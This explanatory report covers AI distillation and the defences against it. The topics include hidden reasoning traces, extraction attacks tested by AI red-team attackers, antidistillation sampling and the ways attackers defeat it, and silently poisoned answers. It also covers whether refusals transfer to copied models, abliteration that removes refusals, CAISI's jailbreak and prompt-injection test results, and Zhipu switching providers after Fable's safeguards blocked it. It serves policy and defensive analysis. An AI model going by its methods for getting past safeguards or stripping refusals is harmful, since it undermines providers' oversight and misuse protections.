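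The teacher model had done only permitted work, yet training on its full traces helped the student model exploit software. OpenAI concluded that large numbers of traces can teach skills beyond the original tasks. It plans further tests with other student models and training methods.

### Reconstructing the reasoning

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* argues that most earlier experiments stopped too soon, because a capable developer would follow distillation with reinforcement learning. Distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes those successes more frequent. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, but they can be rare. A student that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has about an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

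The researchers used a weak model to turn summaries and final answers into approximate reasoning traces. The traces only had to be useful for training, even if they differed from the hidden reasoning. Immediately after distillation, a student model trained on them did worse than one trained on full traces, but the difference almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. The researchers got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, whose full traces they had obtained through a flaw in the APIs. They reported their findings to the companies.

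All of these tests were on mathematics, with students of at most three billion parameters (weights), far smaller than the models that the accused developers train. OpenAI also trained its students with reinforcement learning, after which the gap had shrunk from 11.8 to 7.8 points on SEC-bench Pro but grown from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench. However, OpenAI used only a little reinforcement learning, and its student learned from the summaries without any reconstruction. Summaries may also protect long cybersecurity tasks better than mathematics problems, although the researchers expect their attack to work on long tasks too.

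Even if a developer can use reinforcement learning to make up for the reasoning that summaries leave out, distillation then takes more computing power. Reinforcement learning uses more computing power than any other part of training after the initial stage, so a developer short of advanced chips would find it harder to recover the loss.

### Blocking attempts to extract the reasoning

Summarizing reasoning traces does little good if a distiller can still get the full ones. OpenAI trains its models to refuse attempts to extract their reasoning but still answer ordinary requests for an explanation. Classifiers check incoming requests, outgoing text, and what the model sends to outside tools, where reasoning could leak without appearing in the answer.

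OpenAI and Anthropic have also changed how their APIs handle encrypted reasoning. A customer's software normally sends the earlier conversation back with each new request, including the model's reasoning in encrypted form. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user who edited that conversation could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. The API now rejects a request if the text before the encrypted reasoning has changed, unless the developer has chosen to have the reasoning dropped instead.

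On several models, only the account that produced the encrypted reasoning, or one linked to it, can reuse that reasoning. This makes fake accounts less interchangeable, because after Anthropic bans one, the operator can't move its encrypted reasoning to an unlinked account.

The rule against edited conversations covers every API account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Claude Opus 5.5 and three other models, it so far applies only to API accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because they had the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse. Exempting older accounts spares established customers, but it also exempts any operator who already holds such accounts.

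OpenAI tested its defences with six AI models playing the attacker. They saw only what an outside user would see and changed their approach in response to the results. 日本時事新聞 gives these average success rates:

| Reasoning the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra at launch | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

At these rates, 100,000 attempts to extract an earlier request's reasoning would once have succeeded 54,000 times and would now succeed 200 times. An operator would succeed more often, about 900 times, by targeting the current request. But each of the other 99,100 attempts would give OpenAI another chance to identify the accounts. The test does not show how much of the improvement came from the new defences, because the two models also differ in other ways. Skilled people might also find techniques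 that the six models did not.

Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that, in actual use, the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". This is the fall of 90 to 99% that Anthropic announced in October. The estimate only counts extraction that Anthropic recognises, so if some distillers had switched to a method it could not detect, that would also look like a reduction.

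Hiding a model's reasoning does little to stop a developer from using the model as a grader, as DeepSeek did with Claude, because the developer mainly needs the grade. OpenAI's usage policy has forbidden using its models as graders to build a competing model since November 2026, but OpenAI still has to detect it. Refusing a whole category of requests is more effective. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* considers Fable's cybersecurity restrictions, which frustrated Zhipu, a sensible compromise in that field. A provider could hardly refuse programming requests, which are much of what its customers pay for.

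### Antidistillation sampling

A provider can also change how the model chooses its words. A language model picks each token at random from a probability distribution, and often several tokens would be acceptable. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, favours tokens that would harm a student model trained on them.

The provider doesn't know the attacker's model, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called a proxy student. Let θ be the proxy's weights and L(θ) its loss, or error, on a task the provider wants to protect. Training the proxy on a token y that follows the text x moves its weights in the direction ∇log p_θ(y | x), which makes y more likely. A small step in that direction changes the loss in proportion to

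h(y) = ⟨∇L(θ), ∇log p_θ(y | x)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product of the two directions, which is positive if they broadly agree. Since ∇L(θ) points towards a higher loss, a positive h(y) means that training on y would make the proxy worse at the task. The teacher then chooses each token with a probability proportional to

p_T(y | x) × exp(λ h(y))

Here p_T is the teacher's normal probability and λ sets the strength of the defence. If λ is zero, the probabilities don't change. Suppose the teacher normally gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and their values of h are −1 and +1. With λ at 0.5, the probabilities become about 36% and 64%, so the second token is now more likely than the first. Many such changes make a trace less useful for training, but they also cause the teacher to make more mistakes.

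Calculating h exactly for every possible token would take too long, so the method estimates it by comparing how slightly different versions of the proxy score each token.

Libon and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In its original evaluation, the method cut the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. But that evaluation assumed an attacker who asks each question once and trains on the unedited answers. When Libon and colleagues removed obvious defects from the collected text, the student recovered much of the lost accuracy. When they also made twice as many queries as they had questions, it recovered almost completely at the three mildest of five settings. If the API let the attacker choose how an answer begins, recovery was nearly complete at all five settings, given enough queries. Some providers allow this, but Anthropic has removed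 the option from its newer models.

Fake accounts can supply those extra queries. The hypothetical developer with 600,000 prompts and 200 accounts could double its queries by running the campaign for 60 days instead of 30, or by using 400 accounts. A provider can't easily forbid repeated questions, because honest customers also try again after a bad answer. If the altered model is right 70% of the time, a customer needs about 1.4 attempts on average to get a correct answer. Libon and colleagues found that at the stronger settings, an attacker who made only as many attempts as an honest customer would need recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

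Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, studied an attacker who makes no extra queries but gives more weight in training to the traces that help the student most. They also proposed a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts, which blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a weaker model. The teacher then tends to avoid tokens that the weaker model would find unlikely. They got these results on GSM8K:

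| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the ordinary student's accuracy by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only five. To get this effect, the provider would have to give every customer about 40% more wrong answers and take nearly three times as long to generate each response. An attacker who also made extra queries or rewrote the traces could recover more of the lost accuracy.

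Reinforcement learning weakened the defence too. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* describes a test with a very small student and three levels of alteration. At the levels that cut the teacher's accuracy by 10% and 30%, the student ended up almost as good as one trained on unaltered traces, and better than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. Only the highest level, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 86%, caused the student lasting harm.

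In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that antidistillation sampling sometimes produced a correct answer after garbled reasoning, with meaningless fragments or a sudden change of language. They instead train a small addition to the teacher in advance, so the provider doesn't have to run a proxy student for every token. They report that this substantially reduces what students learn while keeping the teacher's accuracy and fluency close to normal. However, they assume the attacker trains in the standard way, and the same assumption made earlier defences look stronger than they were.

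### Altered and rewritten answers

A provider can limit the damage to honest customers by altering answers only for accounts it suspects, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend. Some alterations are meant to make recorded sessions less useful as training data. Libon and colleagues mention that leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that the API could silently add made-up tool descriptions to a session. A student model trained on recordings of such sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist.

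These alterations work best if the distiller doesn't notice them. A distiller who spots poisoned data can discard it, and one with many accounts can compare the answers they get to the same question. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers whether a distiller could detect the altered traces.

The provider can also rewrite a trace after the model has finished it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues tested this in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. Their method reduced the student's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's rose slightly. Allouah and colleagues examined the published data and found that rewriting had shortened the median trace from 240 words to two. The method worked largely by deleting the reasoning, which also leaves the customer with nothing to check.

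Silent alteration is particularly unfair to customers whom the provider suspects by mistake, because they may put subtly altered code into a product without knowing it. If the provider closed their accounts instead, they would at least know and could complain.

### Costs to honest customers

Customers lose information even when summaries of the reasoning are accurate. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents. A trace is not always reliable, but it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Without it, the agent may do more damage before anyone notices. Outside researchers also lose material, since some prominent early research on reasoning relied on Gemini's visible traces.

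The new rules on encrypted reasoning also affect honest developers who edit earlier parts of a conversation. Their software may replace old messages with a summary to save space, shorten search results, or change the available tools partway through a task. If the API then drops the earlier reasoning, the model has to redo it, which takes more time and tokens and can produce a worse answer. OpenAI and Anthropic offer ways to shorten a conversation without this loss, but developers have to adapt their software to use them. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own applications do not have to change anything.

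Hiding the reasoning also has some benefits for customers. Traces can contain private information. If they are tied to one account, someone who finds a leaked transcript can't use another account to read the reasoning in it. Summaries can also leave out passwords and API keys that a model has memorised.

Classifiers also inconvenience customers when they block ordinary requests. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's document, unlike Anthropic's announcement, gives no false-positive rate, so it is unclear how many legitimate requests OpenAI blocks to keep extraction as low as 0.2%. Competition limits how much inconvenience a provider can impose, because customers can move to a model that is easier to use. Distillers can also switch models, which is why Anthropic has urged other companies to adopt similar defences.

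### How much data a student needs

The Frontier Model Forum points out that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the developer obtains and on the computing power available for training. The amount of data varied widely between two well-known projects from 2025. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to train smaller models on the outputs of R1. For s1, Muennighoff and colleagues trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 problems with reasoning from a Gemini model.

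The largest campaign Anthropic has reported collected 151 million exchanges. Cutting that by 90 to 99% would leave 1.5 million to 15 million, which is 2 to 19 times the 800,000 samples and at least 1,500 times the number s1 used. By this comparison, even a 99% cut would leave enough data to train a useful model.

The comparison is rough because Anthropic's estimate counts reasoning tokens, not exchanges. A distiller who could no longer extract any reasoning might still collect all 151 million answers and their summaries. But many of those exchanges may never have yielded full reasoning, in which case a 99% cut would leave fewer than 1.5 million traces.

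The result is different if we count tokens. A developer extracting 10 billion reasoning tokens, at 5,000 per trace, would collect two million traces. A cut of 90 to 99% would leave 20,000 to 200,000, which is far more than s1 used but well below DeepSeek's 800,000.

A training sample may also take more than one exchange. If each programming task takes 50 exchanges, the remaining 1.5 million to 15 million exchanges would make about 30,000 to 300,000 complete tasks.

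The small number of examples in s1 can also mislead. s1 selected its 1,000 problems from about 59,000, and the student was already a capable model. The examples mainly taught it to apply what it knew to difficult mathematics and science questions. DeepSeek's smaller models did not match R1 even after training on 800,000 samples.

Harder skills also need more data or a better student. With no defence in place, Allouah and colleagues trained the same small model on about 5,000 problems from each of two collections. It solved 57% of the school maths problems in GSM8K but only 15% of the harder problems in MATH. A defence that leaves a distiller with 5,000 traces might therefore protect a difficult skill reasonably well but barely protect an easy one.

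The 90 to 99% cut affects only new extraction. Developers can still use the traces they collected earlier to teach a student model what older models could do. To catch up with a newer model, they need new traces, so these defences are most useful if they are in place on the day the model comes out.

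## What copied models mean for containing dangerous capabilities

AI companies and US officials worry that distillers also copy abilities that could help people attack computer networks or develop weapons. A provider can keep such abilities behind safeguards in its own model but has no control over a student model. The argument that fake accounts defeat containment has four steps:

1. A student model can acquire dangerous abilities by training on a leading model's answers.
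2. It does not acquire the leading model's safeguards.
3. If its developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them.
4. Anyone can then use the dangerous abilities without the safeguards, however well the original provider protects its own model.

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" the original models' safeguards. By September, it was saying that the safeguards "do not transfer". In October, it wrote that companies had in practice released distilled models without proportionally robust safeguards. Researchers can check the October claim by testing the released models, because it is about what developers did. Checking the earlier claims about distillation itself requires training experiments.

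Kratsios wrote in the White House's April memo that distillation can strip away the guardrails meant to keep a model's outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios. A model could lose those guardrails without becoming any more useful to someone building a weapon.

### Do dangerous abilities pass to the student?

Distillation passes on some abilities. When Allouah and colleagues trained a small Llama model on reasoning from three commercial models, its score on school maths problems rose from about 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on just the questions and final answers raised it to 3%.

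A provider can't fully contain a dangerous ability by refusing dangerous requests, because the general reasoning a copied model learns from other answers is useful in almost every field. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about chemistry.

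Anthropic's September report does not give the size of the effect. The danger also depends on how capable the finished model is, and a student model may improve a lot but still be far behind its teacher.

### Which safeguards could a student learn?

A provider's safeguards include refusals trained into the model's weights, as well as classifiers and monitoring that run separately on the provider's systems. A distiller receives only text, so it doesn't get the classifiers or the monitoring. The second premise is therefore true for those two safeguards, though the student's developer can build its own versions of them.

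Distillers ask mostly for programming and reasoning, which rarely lead to refusals, and they filter out the refusals they get. The student model's training data therefore contains few examples from which it could learn to refuse.

Refusals may also transfer poorly when a student model is trained on a teacher model's text. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) trained teachers to refuse whenever a hidden trigger appeared, which they did almost perfectly, but students trained on their text inherited little of this behaviour. Students trained on the teachers' output probabilities, which an outside distiller normally can't see, inherited substantially more. Broad abilities transferred through text much more easily, in some cases even when the text consisted only of number sequences. Ordinary refusals cover many kinds of request and don't depend on a secret trigger, so they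 might transfer better than these did.

Most student models already refuse some requests before distillation. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. The template that formats each training prompt made this worse. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) examined the same problem in a student that learned only from a medical model's safe answers and never saw a refusal.

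Other results are more mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned models:

| Measure | Instruction-tuned models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers to harmless prompts | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers to harmless prompts | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Private information leaked in one type of attack | 96.5% | 49.7% |

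The distilled models were slightly more toxic and showed about twice as much stereotyping, but they protected private information much better. These measures are weak evidence of whether a model would help someone attack a network.

The teacher's character may also matter. *Imprinting* (2026) tested how students decide when an operational goal conflicts with human welfare. Training on correct answers to ordinary questions shifted those decisions towards or away from safety, depending on the teacher. *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (2026) reaches a compatible result in a mathematical model, where a teacher that recognises hazards well improves the safety its student can achieve. A student of Claude might therefore pick up some of Claude's caution. Few evaluations would reveal this because, as *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*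 (2026) notes, they usually measure whether the student has kept the teacher's abilities, not whether it has also picked up safety traits.

### What changes when the weights are public

If a developer runs the student on its own servers, it can add classifiers, ban abusive users, and correct or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, people can download the model and run it on their own computers without these controls, and deleting the original download page does not remove their copies.

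People can also remove the refusals from a model they have downloaded. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), mentions a technique for this called abliteration. A model's tendency to refuse corresponds largely to one direction in its internal activations, which a user can suppress without retraining the model. Even a copied model that had learned all of Claude's refusals would therefore be unsafe in the hands of a skilled user. Refusals matter more for people who lack that skill or who use the model through a company that hosts it.

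Any developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of the model in this way, whether or not it copied another company's model. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, also has public weights. A developer that distilled a model but kept the weights private could still protect it. The third premise therefore depends on whether the developer publishes the weights, which it decides after the distillation is over.

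Distillation does let a developer without Anthropic's safeguards make that decision about abilities that came partly from Claude. The resulting models can spread quickly. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to CAISI. CAISI also found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had in the same period, but a capable attacker needs only one download.

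The original provider's safeguards are not perfect either. Anthropic found that the Russian espionage group that automatically rewrote its malware had used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, despite Claude's refusals and classifiers. But Anthropic could see what the group was doing, ban its accounts and share what it had learned with the authorities. If the group had run a downloaded model, no provider would have had a record of its requests.

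### Government tests of suspected copies

CAISI has tested several models from developers accused of distillation. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four US models on 19 benchmarks. One test used overtly malicious requests and a common jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the US models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* instead gives ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the US models on requests such as help with phishing and malware. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so the results don't reflect any filters DeepSeek may use on its service.

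In July 2026, CAISI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which it thought was probably the most capable model with public weights at its release. Later that month, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). These were the main results on safeguards:

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Malicious requests with a common jailbreak | Answered 94% |
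| GLM-5.2 | 30 malicious cyber requests, with and without public jailbreaks | Refused most |
| GLM-5.2 | 10 tasks developing software exploits | Refused none |
| GLM-5.2 | Sensitive biology questions | Answered more than US models, but fewer than other Chinese models |
| Kimi K3 | Exploit development and an attack on a simulated network | Safeguards did not prevent it from trying |

GLM-5.2's results differ because CAISI gave the 30 cyber requests a clearly malicious purpose, while the exploit tasks only asked the model to build an exploit from a known weakness, as security researchers legitimately do. Someone who wants to misuse the model can leave out the malicious purpose and present the request as a technical exercise.

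The samples are small. With 30 requests, each answer changes the compliance rate by more than three percentage points. A model that typically refused a quarter of exploit tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none in a sample of ten. The biology test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 without any added classifiers, but tested the US models with all the safeguards that the public gets. This fairly reflects what a misuser would face with each model, since anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can run it without classifiers. However, the results are a poor measure of how the models' trained refusals compare, because a classifier may have blocked some requests that a US model would have answered.

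CAISI turned off the US models' classifiers for the tests of ability. GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The strongest US models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

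In the simulated attack, the models had to take over a corporate network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, a job that would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the strongest US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and two US models did so six and seven times.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and nothing happened if the model set off a security alert. TechInformed cautions that Kimi K3's success does not show how reliably it could attack real companies. But someone with the weights can run the model as many times as they can afford. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is about 88%, though a real network's defenders might notice the failed attempts.

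CAISI's evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not measure how often the models complied with harmful requests. The published tests therefore support Anthropic's October statement only for some of the suspected copies and some kinds of request.

### Distillation or the developer's own choices?

A model may have weak safeguards because distillation damaged its refusals, or because its developer never put much effort into safety training. CAISI's tests can't distinguish these explanations. If DeepSeek did little safety training, for example, its model would have complied with harmful requests even without using any of Claude's answers.

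Developers' choices seem to affect how safe a copied model is. CAISI describes DeepSeek's R1-0528, which answered 94% of malicious requests, as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. DeepSeek evidently controlled how the model treated political subjects. If it used Claude's answers to do this, as Anthropic suspects, a developer could use the same method to teach a copied model to refuse requests about weapons.

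Zhipu's GLM-5.2 also resisted some attacks much better than DeepSeek's earlier models. CAISI found in 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. In 2026, CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none worked. Anthropic accuses both developers of extensive distillation, so distillation alone is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the tests differed, and all developers had learned more about such attacks by 2026.

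To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers would have to train two copies of the same base model. One copy would learn from a leading model's answers and the other from an equal amount of material from another source, such as answers written by people. Both would then get the same safety training and face the same malicious requests, without classifiers. Suppose the distilled copy answered 30% of the requests and the other copy 28%. Distillation would have added only two percentage points, even if the base model had answered 10%.

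*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* comes close to this design because it compares students before and after distillation. But it doesn't show whether other training data would have done the same damage. The experiments also adjusted only a small set of added weights and relied on other AI models to judge whether answers were harmful. The researchers expect similar results from full training but don't know how large the effect would be.

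Other kinds of training probably do some of the same damage. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* cites earlier evidence that even small updates to a model can disrupt its refusals. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* found that, on some measures, distillation preserved trustworthy behaviour better than two other ways of training a model to reason.

If the developer's choices are the main cause, stopping distillation would not make its models refuse more. The developer would reach the same abilities later and release them with equally weak safeguards. In that case, governments could do more by persuading developers to test and protect their models before publishing the weights.

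### Zhipu's search for weaker safeguards

Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu worked to improve the model's cyber ability. According to Anthropic, its researchers turned public records of software vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They then needed a strong model to solve the challenges so that GLM could learn from its solutions.

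After Fable's safeguards frustrated the attempt, Zhipu switched to two less protected models. It used the other US company's model to solve the challenges and Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions.

The case is good evidence that safeguards against misuse can also hinder distillation. Zhipu had accounts, prompts and a clear plan, but still could not get what it wanted from Fable. Such a safeguard works without identifying fake accounts, because it blocks the same dangerous task for every user.

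But Fable's safeguards protected only Fable. A distiller can compare providers and extract a shared capability from the one that refuses least. If four companies' models can all solve Zhipu's challenges and three refuse, Zhipu still gets its solutions from the fourth. Older models create the same problem if a provider leaves them available with weaker safeguards.

Zhipu's choice also suggests what it could still learn from each model. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 already matched Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, so the next version might not have learned much from Opus 4.6's solutions. Opus 4.6 could still be a useful grader, since checking an exploit is often easier than finding one. To limit this kind of help, a provider has to consider how its model grades dangerous work as well as whether the model produces it.

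Strict safeguards still don't prevent a distiller from collecting general reasoning, which may indirectly improve the student model's cyber ability. They also block some security professionals who want to test their own systems. The account of Zhipu's attempt comes only from Anthropic.

Restricting who can use a model goes further. Anthropic has not seen any distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. A provider with few approved customers can check each one in person, which makes several thousand fake accounts useless. But the provider gives up most of the revenue it could earn from that model, and defenders it hasn't approved can't use it.

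### How much do these developers owe to distillation?

Even a perfect defence against fake accounts would contain dangerous capabilities only if the developers copying the models could not acquire those capabilities in other ways. The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development rather than a supplement to it.

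Scale is weak evidence for such a strong claim. It shows that the developers want the data, but resold access is cheap enough that a company might collect 100 million exchanges for a modest improvement. The agencies do not compare models trained with and without those exchanges, and the wrong dates in their lists of source models make it harder to tell where an ability came from.

Other analysts regard distillation as one of several factors. CNAS names three ways Chinese developers could catch up: closing the computing gap, industrial espionage and distillation. They could close the computing gap by smuggling chips, renting foreign hardware remotely or making their own chips. Toner's Senate testimony similarly treats distillation as one part of a larger training process.

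Just Security supports sanctions against the distillers but acknowledges that their efficiency gains came partly from engineering. It reports that a senior US official believed DeepSeek had trained a model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Chinese companies have also carried training data to data centres in Southeast Asia. The United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites. Distillation may therefore be particularly valuable to Chinese developers, because it lets them replace some of their own computing with a competitor's, but they still need chips to train the student model.

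The lag between Chinese and American models does not show whether Chinese developers rely mainly on copying. Just Security puts the lag at about seven months on average since 2023, and CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April 2026. We would expect a steady lag if Chinese developers mainly copied each new American model, because they would have to wait until they could access it. But developers who did their own research with fewer chips could also stay a constant distance behind.

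DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on a private programming test than on a public one. On the public test, SWE-bench Verified, it solved 74% of the problems, compared with 81% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. A model might show this pattern if it had learned mostly from examples of familiar tasks, or if its developer had tuned it for public benchmarks, with or without anyone else's data.

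The new defences may provide better evidence of how much developers depend on distillation. Kratsios argued in April that those who depend on it have built on "fragile foundations". Cutting the data they collect by 90 to 99% should noticeably slow their next generation of models if distillation is the core of their strategy. If it is one factor among several, they should fall only a little further behind. The results will be hard to interpret because developers can still use data they collected earlier, and their access to chips may change at the same time.

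How much distillation speeds up a developer matters more for containment than for fairness. Suppose a Chinese developer would need 12 months to reach a dangerous ability on its own and six months with distillation. Stopping distillation would then delay the developer by six months. If it could reach the ability in seven months on its own, the delay would be only one month. Stopping distillation would not contain the ability permanently in either case.

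### What defenders can do with a delay

A delay is most useful in cybersecurity, because defenders can use a new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have one like it. Suppose defenders can repair a tenth of the remaining weaknesses each month. After four months, the time GLM-5.2 took to match Opus 4.6's cyber ability, 66% of the weaknesses would remain, and after eight months, 43% would. Doubling the delay would therefore leave attackers about a third fewer weaknesses to find.

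This requires defenders to have access to the new model and software owners to install the repairs. Safeguards that block most cyber work could waste part of the delay if they also block the people doing the repairs. Many hospitals and small companies take months to update their systems, so they would benefit less.

Biological defenses are harder to put in place than software updates. Developing vaccines and building stockpiles can take years, so a few extra months may make little difference. But companies that make DNA to order could use that time to improve how they screen customers and sequences, which would make a dangerous model less useful even after its release.

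Governments can use the time to test models and warn people about them, if they act quickly. A former State Department official who led AI diplomacy writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months. The Kimi K3 assessment came out a week after the model, before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights. That left Moonshot a few days to add safeguards or postpone publication.

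Better detection delays the public spread of each new ability by the same amount. If a provider increases the gap from four months to eight, every later ability reaches the public eight months after the provider first has it, as long as the defence keeps working. The gap doesn't grow each year, so defenders have the same eight months to prepare for each new threat. If models improve faster, defenders have to prepare for a larger jump in ability in that time.

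Detection can at most delay a developer that has another way to get the ability, such as its own research, a less protected provider or transcripts from a reseller. It can also at most delay a developer that needs only a few thousand examples, because no detector reliably stops a campaign that small. Detection comes too late for abilities that are already in models with public weights. It could provide lasting containment only if the developer can't get the ability independently, copying it takes a very large number of exchanges, and every provider that has it protects it about equally well.
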